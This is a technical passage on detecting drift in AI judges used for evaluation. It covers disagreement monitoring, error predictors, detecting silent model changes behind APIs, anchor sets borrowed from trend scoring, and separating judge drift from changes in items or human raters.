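**Consistency.** The operator can run the judge twice on each item and count how often the verdict changes. If the judge passes an item with probability p, the two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for an item the judge passes half the time, 18% for one it passes 90% of the time, and zero for one it always gets wrong. Running the judge twice doubles the cost of judging, and a change in the supplier's servers can change how often the verdicts differ even if the judge's accuracy stays the same.

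**A second judge.** In the earlier two-judge example, a decline in the first judge alone raises their disagreement rate from 20% to 30%. With 2,000 items a day, that increase is about 11 standard errors, so it would be obvious on the first day, compared with 6.6 days for the calibrated CUSUM. But the rate also rises if only the second judge changes, and it can stay the same if both judges decline in the same way.

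Some methods train a new model to disagree with the original as much as possible. Detectron, for example, trains a model to match the original on old data while contradicting it on new data, and treats success as a sign of harmful change. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, tested Detectron on health survey data. It detected at least 96% of harmful changes, but about 60% of its alarms were false. False alarms can occur because, even when the original model still classifies every new item correctly, it is often possible to find another model that fits the old data but disagrees on the new data.

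*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model, the student, to copy the predictions of the deployed model, the teacher. A Page-Hinkley test then monitors how often the two differ. For an AI judge, the operator would train the student on the judge's verdicts from when it was accepted for use. If the supplier later replaced the judge, the student would still imitate the old one, so it should disagree with the new one more often.

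The experiments used 19 data streams and retrained the teacher after each alarm. The next table gives the teacher's kappa on three of these streams:

| Stream | Never retrained | Retrained after STUDD alarms | Retrained after alarms from all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects with a sudden change | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Body posture | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

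STUDD missed the harmful change in bicycle rentals. Across all 19 streams, it required fewer labels for retraining than any other detector, but it had the worst average accuracy rank of the four methods that detect change without labels. It therefore suits an operator who mainly wants to avoid unnecessary checks, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a judge is still reliable.

### Tracking predicted errors

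An error predictor is more closely tied to the judge's performance because it learns from past mistakes. Amoukou and colleagues combine one with Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which compares the average error since launch with the error at acceptance. The procedure has four steps:

1. Use one set of labelled items to train a model that predicts the size of the deployed model's error from the item alone.
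2. Use another labelled set to choose two cut-offs, one for what counts as a high true error and one for what counts as a high predicted error. Among pairs of cut-offs for which at most a chosen share of the flagged items are false flags (20% in the experiments), pick the pair that catches the most high-error items.
3. Flag each new item whose predicted error is above its cut-off, and track the share of items flagged since launch.
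4. Subtract the share of false flags measured in step 2. Raise an alarm if a lower confidence bound on the result exceeds an upper bound on the acceptance level by more than a chosen tolerance.

With yes-or-no verdicts, every disagreement counts as a high error, so the operator chooses only the cut-off for predicted errors. Suppose the predictor flags 60% of disagreements and 2.5% of agreements. The table shows the flagged items as a share of all items, ignoring sampling error:

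| | At acceptance | Disagreement rises to 25% | Only false flags rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged disagreements | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| Flagged agreements | 2.1% | 1.9% | 8.5% |
| All flagged items | 11.1% | 16.9% | 17.5% |
| All flagged items minus 2.1% | 9.0% | 14.8% | 15.4% |

Amoukou and colleagues propose two versions of the alarm. The cautious version compares the last row with the full disagreement rate at acceptance, 15%, and misses the decline because the predictor fails to flag 40% of disagreements. The more sensitive version compares the last row with the 9% of items that were both flagged and wrong at acceptance, so it can detect the decline.

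Control of false alarms depends on the assumption that false flags, averaged over the time since launch, never make up a larger share of items than they did at acceptance. The last column shows what can happen when this assumption fails. Suppose the predictor has learned to associate long conversations with mistakes, and users start having long conversations that the judge handles well. False flags rise to 8.5%, and both versions eventually raise an alarm although disagreement is still 15%.

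In the experiments, the assumption held only about half the time. Most violations were small, often less than one percentage point. Amoukou and colleagues consider this minor compared with the 20% chance of a false alarm they allow. An operator would have to label new items to confirm that violations are equally small for a judge.

The predictors could be useful without being accurate. In one set of experiments, the researchers removed certain groups from a model's training data and gradually reintroduced them after deployment. The error predictors explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, but the sensitive version detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These figures are not directly comparable, because each method had its own definition of a harmful shift, based on what it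 would have detected with the true errors.

Another experiment used US census data. It applied models trained to predict incomes in one state in 2014 to other states and years, introducing the change after 3,300 observations. The sensitive version detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. On average, its alarms came 427 observations after the change. Averaging the predicted errors detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

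These results come from changes in the items, and a predictor that has learned where the model is weak is well suited to detecting such changes. If a supplier replaces the judge but the items stay the same, the predictor flags the same share of them as before. An operator could add the judge's verdict to the predictor's inputs, but the predictor would still have been trained only on the old judge's mistakes.

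### Using the model's own uncertainty

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use the model's own uncertainty in place of a trained error predictor. They designed their monitor for models that keep adapting to unlabelled data after deployment. The uncertainty must be higher on most wrong answers than on most right ones, but it does not have to be well calibrated.

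Their assumption is weaker than that of Amoukou and colleagues because it allows false flags to increase by up to the share of errors that the monitor misses. In the example above, the predictor misses 40% of the disagreements, or 6% of all items, so false flags could rise from 2.1% to 8.1% without breaking the assumption. Like the cautious version above, the monitor can miss a real decline because it compares its estimate with the full acceptance error.

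The researchers allowed a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm and used 1,000 labelled images for calibration. On severely distorted images, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method. It correctly raised no alarm on undistorted images or on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the permitted limit.

The assumption usually held after an initial period. The exception was a test in which a model received severely distorted images from the start, and there the assumption failed throughout. This exception matters for an AI judge because the model did not adapt, and Schirmer and colleagues explain that their method adjusts the uncertainty cut-off only when the model changes. The assumption held for the same unadapted model in another test, where the distortion increased gradually. An operator can't tell in advance which case applies, and checking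 the assumption requires human labels.

### Detecting a new model behind an API

Many operators reach their judge through an API, which connects them to a model on a supplier's computers. Faults in the supplier's systems can alter the judge's output, as can the silent updates described earlier. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

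A language model writes text in small units called tokens. Before choosing each one, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to detect changes. They send the single letter "x" several times, request one token of output each time, and average the log-probability of each candidate token. Later they repeat the process and calculate:

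test statistic = average over tokens of |old average − new average|

Repeated requests give slightly different numbers even if the model is unchanged, partly because the server processes them alongside other users' requests. A permutation test accounts for this noise. It pools the old and new responses, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the one observed between old and new.

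To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models. They report accuracy as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance level. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915 and could detect a single step of fine-tuning, or one small training update. Asking 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, but hourly checks would cost $332 a year, compared with $0.14 for log-probability tracking.

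The main limitation is access, since only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log-probabilities. The 2026 method needs only the output tokens. It looks for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied as the most likely. At temperature zero, a model normally chooses its most likely token, but its response to a border input varies among the tied tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and the same token then appears every time.

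To find border inputs, the operator sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers differ. The operator samples each of these prompts 50 times as a reference and checks it regularly. With two equally likely tokens, three new samples from an unchanged model are all the same 25% of the time, so checking a single prompt with three samples gives too many false alarms. Ten samples reduce this to 0.2%. Chauvin and colleagues instead average the differences over five prompts with three samples each.

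| Method | Needs log-probabilities? | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Yes | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | No | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Algebra questions | No | 0.878 | $332 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices. The border-input result comes from a later test with more models and a wider range of changes, so small differences in AUC mean little. AUC also doesn't measure the false-alarm rate in use. Hourly checks mean 8,760 tests a year, so a 1% false-alarm rate per test would produce about 88 false alarms.

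In live use, the researchers therefore reported only large changes. Log-probability tracking found 37 suspected changes in more than four months of hourly checks on 189 services, or 0.86 per service per year. No supplier confirmed any of them. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one said it makes changes regularly. Border inputs revealed eight lasting changes on 53 services in 23 days. One matched a supplier's public notice that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The researchers found border inputs on only 78% of the 131 services they searched, so the method can't cover every service.

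*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a fixed set of prompts for every service instead of searching for border inputs. Each check takes 800 short requests, and the monitor uses e-values to combine the evidence over time. In controlled tests, it detected changes of model, software and numerical precision at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature. It produced no false alarms in these tests. The monitor adopts a new baseline after each detected change, so an operator who wants to compare today's judge with the accepted one also has to keep the original fingerprint.

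These tests can detect that a judge changed, but not whether it got worse. Leshin and colleagues describe an alarm that the supplier traced to a switch of hardware after a machine failed. Chauvin and colleagues found a case in which the text of the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial change in how the service encoded text. The letter "x" is also unrelated to the judge's rubric. To find out whether a change affected the verdicts, the operator needs new human labels or the judge's scores on an anchor set.

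An operator who runs the judge on their own computers with fixed weights doesn't need these tests, because they already know when the model or its software changes. But *PromptOps* (2026) notes that such a judge's agreement with people can still decline when the items or company policies change.

### When to request labels and when to raise an alarm

Most proxy signals should prompt extra human labelling rather than an alarm about the judge. The operator should respond less readily to proxies that often react to harmless changes. If each warning leads to 200 extra labels, a model-change test that gives 0.86 warnings a year requires about 170 extra labels a year. A score monitor that gives a warning every week requires 10,400, which is more than the regular budget of 7,300.

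A reasonable limit is one warning a month, which adds 2,400 labels a year at 200 labels per warning. Suppose the operator confirms a decline when people disagree with the judge on at least 40 of the 200 items. An unchanged judge will reach that threshold about 3% of the time, adding roughly 0.4 false alarms a year. If the judge's disagreement rate has risen to 25%, the check will detect it about 96% of the time. When a proxy reacts on the first day and labelling takes another, the operator can confirm the decline in two days. Setting the regular CUSUM to one false alarm every two years keeps the total at about one a year.

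The regular random sample must continue even when no proxy signals a problem, because it is the only protection against a change in people's standard. Solozobov, Cerqueira, Amoukou, Schirmer and their colleagues tested ordinary classifiers, not AI judges. An operator can use past labels to check whether disagreement is more common on items that a proxy flags, but a proxy that identifies difficult items now may still miss later mistakes.

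A proxy may raise an alarm by itself in three situations. One is when the change itself requires action, for example because a hospital has approved only one version of a judge. The alarm should then report that the model has changed, not that agreement has declined.

Another is when the judge's pass rate is no longer compatible with acceptable agreement. The disagreement rate can never be smaller than the gap between the judge's pass rate and people's:

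disagreement rate ≥ |judge's pass rate − people's pass rate|

If people have always passed between 65% and 75% of items and the judge suddenly passes 95%, the judge disagrees with people on at least 20% of items, unless the product has improved far beyond its usual range. That is enough for an immediate alarm, although labels are still needed to rule out such an improvement.

The third situation is when waiting would do more harm than a false alarm. If a judge blocks unsafe medical advice and its confidence suddenly collapses, the operator may want to send its cases to human reviewers at once. This makes sense only if the reviewers can handle the volume. Their verdicts then provide the labels needed to tell whether the judge has worsened.

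## Telling a changed judge from changed items or changed humans

When fresh labels confirm that the judge and people disagree more often, the operator still has to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. A replaced model may need recalibration, unfamiliar items may need a better rubric, and raters whose standard has shifted may need new training or guidelines. To check whether the judge has changed, the operator can have it score the same anchor set repeatedly. The items and their stored human labels are fixed, so any change in the results beyond normal run-to-run variation must come from the judge.

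### Trend scoring

Testing organisations have long used this method on human raters, under the name trend scoring. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) compares the performance of American pupils over many years, so a change in how strictly people mark could look like a change in what pupils know. NAEP therefore has its current scorers re-mark a pool of answers from an earlier assessment. For example, scorers in 2020 re-marked nine-year-olds' reading answers from 2012 (NCES, *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*).

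Two scorers don't always agree, even when the standard is stable. NCES, the federal statistics agency responsible for NAEP, therefore compares the agreement between old and new scores with the agreement between two scorers in the earlier year. The two figures should be within 8 percent of each other for two- and three-point questions and within 10 percent for longer scales. For a similar baseline, the operator of an AI judge needs to measure how often the judge changes its verdict when it scores the same item twice on the same day.

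### How the choice of items can imitate drift

Organisations often choose the stored answers by their original score, for example to include enough answers with a rare score. This can make an unchanged standard look harsher or more lenient. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows this with three small tables, combined here. Each row contains 100 answers with a score of 1 or 2.

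| Originally 1 / originally 2 | Originally 1: now 1 / now 2 | Originally 2: now 1 / now 2 | Old average | New average | Size of t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10 / 90 | 5 / 5 | 45 / 45 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 6.83 |
| 80 / 20 | 40 / 40 | 10 / 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4.66 |

In all three rows, the new scorers give half the answers a 1 and half a 2, whatever the original score. Yet they seem much harsher in the second row and more lenient in the third. A paired t-test compares each answer's old and new scores, and a t above about 2 counts as significant. The example exaggerates how random scoring is, but the effect occurs whenever scores contain some luck. Answers chosen for their high scores include some that were lucky, and these tend to score lower the next time.

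The repair is to compare answers only within each original score. Among the answers that first received a 2, the analyst compares the scores a second rater gave at the time with the scores raters give now. If half received a 1 on both occasions, the standard has not moved. One way to combine the comparisons is:

combined statistic = sum of w × (x − y) / √(sum of w² × s²)

For each original score, x is the average second score from the earlier occasion, y is the average new score, s² is the variance of their difference, and w is the share of all original answers with that score.

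In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, the paired t-test gave far too many false alarms when the sample contained equal numbers of each score. The combined statistic gave false alarms about 2% of the time, regardless of how they chose the answers. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, found that reweighting the sample to match the original mix corrects the expected value of the usual statistics but does not guarantee their false-alarm rates. They note that the problem also applies to automated scoring engines.

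An operator can make the same mistake with an AI judge. Suppose 10% of items are so borderline that the judge passes each one half the time. If the operator keeps only the items that the judge and a person agreed on at acceptance, the anchor set starts with no disagreements. An unchanged judge will then disagree with the stored labels on about 3% of the anchors, because it matched the person on some borderline items only by luck. Choosing anchors at random avoids this. If the operator wants extra failures in the set, the judge should score every anchor a second time at acceptance, and the baseline should come from that second run.

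### A second monitor for the judge

*Who Drifted* (2026) uses anchors to separate a changed judge from a worse product. Its main monitor follows the product's quality through the scores of a strong AI judge, so a fall in those scores could have either cause. A second monitor follows only the judge's scores on the anchors. With all scores scaled from 0 to 1, each new score produces a gap:

gap = (judge's score − stored human score + 1) / 2

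A gap of 0.5 means the judge matches the human score, and a higher gap means the judge is more lenient. The baseline is the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set. If the judge becomes more lenient by 0.06, the average gap rises by 0.03.

For each scoring criterion, one e-process bets that the gap has risen and another that it has fallen. The alarm comes when any of them reaches twice the number of criteria divided by the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm. With five criteria and a permitted chance of 10%, that threshold is 100. A guard window of W items then determines the verdict:

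| Main monitor | Anchor monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | None |
| No alarm, or an alarm at some point | Alarm no later than W items after any main alarm | Judge |
| Alarm | No alarm within the next W items | System, meaning the product |

The rule needs the window because a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores, so the main monitor may raise its alarm first. An operator who acted on that alarm at once would blame the product. The rule returns "judge" even if the product has also declined, because the main monitor's evidence is unreliable once its judge has changed.

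The experiments used two datasets of 1,498 items with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains AI assistants' answers rated on five criteria, and TL;DR contains summaries of online posts rated on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items with a change at item 300, and each condition had 60 runs.

### Detecting a new version

In the first realistic test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on every criterion except correctness on HelpSteer2, which barely moved. Detection depended heavily on the number of anchors and how often the judge scored them:

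| Anchors | One anchor scored every | HelpSteer2: runs detected | Median delay | TL;DR: runs detected | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 4 of 60 | 660 items | 4 of 60 | 810 items |
| 150 | 8 items | 37 of 60 | 652 items | 23 of 60 | 516 items |
| 200 | 5 items | 60 of 60 | 498 items | 50 of 60 | 555 items |

The designs in the table differ in two settings, but how often the judge scores anchors probably matters more. In the 900 items after the change, the judge scores an anchor only 45 times under the first design and 180 times under the last. A delay of 498 items in the last design corresponds to about 100 anchor scores. These scores require no new human labels, so the operator in the running example could collect them in one morning.

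None of these runs ended with the product wrongly blamed. But this is weak evidence for the verdict rule, because the new judge version was more lenient and the main monitor responds only to falling scores.

### Blaming the product for a stricter prompt

The second change, which made the judge stricter, is a harder test. The model stayed the same, but its new instructions were to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt.

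| Dataset and criterion | Average shift | Scores that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2: helpfulness | −0.152 | 45.0% |
| HelpSteer2: correctness | −0.120 | 55.1% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence | −0.092 | 62.9% |
| HelpSteer2: complexity | −0.043 | 77.5% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity | +0.025 | 71.0% |
| TL;DR: overall | −0.230 | 26.2% |
| TL;DR: accuracy | −0.097 | 65.7% |
| TL;DR: coverage | −0.193 | 31.9% |
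| TL;DR: coherence | −0.134 | 51.0% |

With 200 anchors and one scored every five items, the anchor monitor's median delay was 370 items on HelpSteer2 and 205 on TL;DR, where the shift was larger. The next table shows how many of the 60 runs in each cell had the rule wrongly return "system".

| Guard window | HelpSteer2: only the judge changed | HelpSteer2: product also declined | TL;DR: only the judge changed | TL;DR: product also declined |
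|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 10 | 19 | 3 | 2 |
| 150 items | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 300 items | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Widening the window from 50 to 300 items reduced the errors from 29 to 10 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and from five to none on TL;DR, but the operator has to wait longer before blaming the product. When the product had also declined, a verdict of "system" was only partly wrong, while a verdict of "judge" left the product's decline to be found later. An operator who repairs the judge should therefore use it to check the product again.

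A decline in the product does not affect the anchors. When only the product declined, the rule attributed the change to the judge in two of 60 runs on each dataset, the same number as when nothing changed. It correctly attributed the change to the product in 41 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 on TL;DR, and missed the decline in most of the others.

Having too few anchor scores can slow detection and, worse, lead the rule to attribute a change in the judge to the product. In a test that artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, the monitor with 50 anchors took more than 400 items to detect the drop. The main monitor usually raised its alarm much earlier, and with a window of 50 items the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. With 200 anchors scored four times as often, these errors fell to zero on HelpSteer2 and five on TL;DR.

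### Three detectors on the same anchors

*Who Drifted* also ran two other detectors on the same anchor scores. One was a z-test on a rolling window, repeated at the 5% level after every anchor. The other was Page-Hinkley, with its threshold calibrated on 60 separate unchanged streams to give false alarms on 10% of them. Each cell gives the HelpSteer2 result first, then the TL;DR result.

| Detector | False alarms on unchanged streams | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
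|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Calibrated Page-Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |

The z-test was quick, with a median delay of 130 items for the new version on HelpSteer2, but it raised so many false alarms that an operator would learn little from any single alarm. Page-Hinkley kept false alarms rare but missed most of the version changes. The comparison did not include a calibrated CUSUM with a fixed baseline, which was the fastest monitor in the running example, so it doesn't show that e-processes are the best choice for anchors.

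The e-process detected the new version in 97% of runs here, but in 60 of 60 runs in the earlier result for the same setting, probably because the two results count detections differently. The comparison of detectors appears not to count runs with an alarm before item 300, when nothing had changed yet. The earlier count of verdicts includes every run that ended with "judge", even if the alarm came too early. On HelpSteer2, the z-test had 16 early alarms, which leaves 44 of 60 runs, or 73%. Two early alarms from the e-process would leave 58 of 60, or 97%.

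### Comparing each anchor with itself

The gap monitor compares every new score with an average over all the anchors, so differences between anchors add noise. An operator who has stored the original judge's scores can instead compare each anchor's new score with its old one. The human label then cancels out, and only the change in the judge remains.

Sunkavalli tested this on five model version changes, which shifted the average essay score by between 19 and 133 points out of 1,000. A paired t-test on 20 essays detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. Monitoring agreement with the human scores on 20 essays detected even the largest shift only 77% of the time. An operator who repeats the t-test every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year and may prefer an anytime-valid test.

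The operator has to save the original scores at acceptance because the old judge may later become unavailable. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to one of the 12 models.

The stored human labels are still needed to tell whether a changed judge has improved or declined. Amazon's Nova Lite scored essays an average of 148 points below the human reference, and its successor scored them only 23 below. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them 56 points below, but version 4.6 scored them 189 below. Newer versions are not reliably better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive judges from two model families on four datasets and found that accuracy improved robustly only between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up.

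The average score on the anchors, like the pass rate on live traffic, can stay the same when changes in opposite directions cancel out. *On the Performance of the Marginal Homogeneity Test to Detect Rater Drift* (Sgammato and Donoghue, 2017) found that the paired t-test had little power against shifts that balance out across score categories. The gap monitor has the same weakness because it bets only on the average gap. An operator with yes-or-no verdicts should therefore count changes in each direction separately.

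Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls before a new version goes into use. It asks three questions in order:

1. Do more than half the scores fall on one value, or do sound and flawed items now score almost the same? If so, the operator should not use the new judge.
2. Has the ranking of items changed more than it does when one version scores them twice? If so, the operator should rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
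3. Do more than 10% of items cross the pass mark? If so, the operator should recalibrate the scores.

The size of a shift on the anchors may not match its size on live traffic. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's anchors, but by only 0.11 on a wider set of research proposals, which is too small to rule out chance. Gemma 4 was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so the average depended on the mix of weak and strong proposals. GPT-5.5, by contrast, was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and by 0.73 on the wider set.

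### What anchors cannot show

An unchanged judge gives the same results on old items, however badly it handles new ones. Suppose a third of the traffic is now questions about a product that did not exist when the operator chose the anchors. If the judge disagrees with people on 45% of these questions and still on 15% of the rest, the overall disagreement rate rises to 25%, while the anchor results stay the same.

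Stored labels can't reveal a change in people's standard either, because they record only the old standard. Such changes do happen. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, found that some raters marking a national English literature exam became more or less accurate over time, while others changed how they used the scale. Measurement Inc. describes a school testing programme in which essay raters grew slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others.

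People's labelling can change within a single sitting. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who had labelled small photographs with an average accuracy of 94.9%. For 18 of them, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. These declines look more like fatigue or lost attention than a new standard, but they would raise disagreement in a judge's monitor in the same way.

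Hidden repeats can help measure changes in how humans label. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studied a figure of speech in research papers and had two annotators each label 80 items twice, without telling them which were repeats. The first annotator gave 61 items the same label both times, and the second gave 67. For the second annotator, the share of recent items labelled "annoying" rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in a batch labelled on other days. Yet only two of that annotator's repeated labels changed to "annoying", and none changed the other way. A rise of 4.4 points would change only three or four labels out of 80, so 80 repeats can easily be too few to detect it.

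### A design with three streams

To separate the causes, the operator needs three streams of evidence:

- **Judge on anchors:** the judge scores the anchors again, and the operator compares the results with its original scores and the stored human labels.
- **People on anchors:** people label some of the anchors again, without seeing the stored labels or the judge's verdicts.
- **People on fresh items:** people label a random sample of new items, as in the running example, and the operator monitors their disagreement with the judge.

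Raters should receive old and new items in one shuffled batch, as with stored items labelled after a warning. A rater who has already labelled an anchor may remember it, so a different trained rater should relabel it if possible.

| Judge on anchors | People on anchors | Disagreement on fresh items | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Steady | No sign of drift |
| Changed | Steady | Higher | The judge changed and agrees less with people |
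| Changed | Steady | Steady | The judge changed with little net effect on current traffic |
| Steady | Changed | Higher | People's standard changed |
| Steady | Steady | Higher | The items changed, or the judge or raters changed on a topic the anchors barely cover |
| Changed | Changed | Higher | Judge and people both changed and moved apart |
| Changed | Changed | Steady | Judge and people moved together |

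"Steady" means only that any change is too small to stand out from the noise. Several causes can act at once, so the table is only a guide to where to look first. If the items seem to have changed, for example, the operator can sort the new disagreements by topic and compare each topic's disagreement rate with its baseline.

Relabelling anchors is the only extra work for people. Suppose a rater with a stable standard changes 10% of labels on a second look, half in each direction. Among 120 relabelled anchors, the net change has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. If people become stricter and fail another tenth of all items, the net change is about ten points, which is more than three standard errors. An operator could collect these 120 labels in less than a week after an alarm about fresh items. If the anchor set contains extra failures, the selection effect described by Donoghue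 and Sgammato applies to people's labels too, so a second person should also label the anchors at acceptance.

If the judge and the people drift together, their disagreement on fresh items stays the same and doesn't trigger an alarm, so the operator has to relabel some anchors routinely. Using four of the 20 daily labels for this allows 120 anchor relabels a month. With the remaining 16 labels a day on fresh items, and the false alarm rate held at one a year, the calibrated CUSUM takes about 7.8 days to detect a sudden decline to 25%, instead of 6.6.

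### When judge and people drift together

Ordinary maintenance can make a judge and its human raters drift together. Operators adjust the judge to match recent human labels, and raters may learn from the judge's verdicts. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested the second influence by showing annotators labels suggested by a language model. Among labels chosen by at least three of five annotators, overlap with the model's labels rose by about 40% or more. Raters who see the judge's verdict before giving their own therefore can't provide an independent check on it.

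The next table shows how recalibration can hide a change. It uses 200 anchors with the same pass rates as the earlier example, in which people start failing answers that cite no source. The operator then rewrites the judge's prompt to match the new human standard.

| On 200 anchors | At acceptance | People become stricter | Operator recalibrates the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 140 | 120 | 120 |
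| Judge passes | 128 | 128 | 108 |
| Judge differs from people's current labels | 30 (15%) | 50 (25%) | 30 (15%) |
| Judge differs from the stored labels | 30 (15%) | 30 (15%) | 50 (25%) |

After recalibration, agreement with current labels is back to normal, though both the judge and the raters now fail 20 anchors that they used to pass. If the operator chose the stricter standard, this is the intended result. But agreement would also look normal if raters gradually got used to a fault and stopped marking it, and the operator then adjusted the judge to match them. The disagreement rate would stay at 15% while more bad answers passed every day.

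Anchor data can show that the judge and the human raters have both changed their standards, but not which standard is right. Someone responsible for the rubric has to read the anchors whose labels changed and decide. When the labels concern factual errors, checking the source material can settle many of these cases.

### Stale anchors and single topics

Anchors become less useful when their labels no longer reflect the standard people should apply. In the last column of the table above, a monitor that used only the stored labels would report a serious decline in a judge that had just been brought up to date. *Who Drifted* therefore recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. The operator should also keep the old labels, because otherwise each relabelling would erase the evidence of a slow change in people's standard.

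Anchors also become stale when the traffic changes. The operator can add recent items in small groups and keep the old anchors alongside them for a while, so that any change in the judge during the overlap shows up on both. Nobody should use the anchors to tune the judge's prompt, because the judge could then improve on them without improving on anything else.

Pooling anchors across topics dilutes a change confined to one topic, as it does with fresh items. Suppose 20 of 200 anchors concern one topic, and an update raises disagreement on that topic from 15% to 45% (from three anchors to nine). Suppose also that an unchanged judge alters 5% of its verdicts between runs. The operator then finds about 16 altered verdicts in the whole set instead of ten. Chance would produce that many in roughly one check in 20. Within the topic, at least six of 20 verdicts have changed. Chance would produce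 that in a given topic in only about one check in 3,000, or in at least one of ten such topics in about one check in 300.

The anchor monitor in *Who Drifted* pools all topics, because separate monitors would divide the anchor scores among them and need higher thresholds. Judge calls are cheap compared with human labels, so an operator can avoid much of this problem by scoring the whole anchor set at once. In the running example, scoring 200 anchors adds a tenth to one day's judging. A topic with only two or three anchors needs more, and people have to label the new ones before the judge changes.
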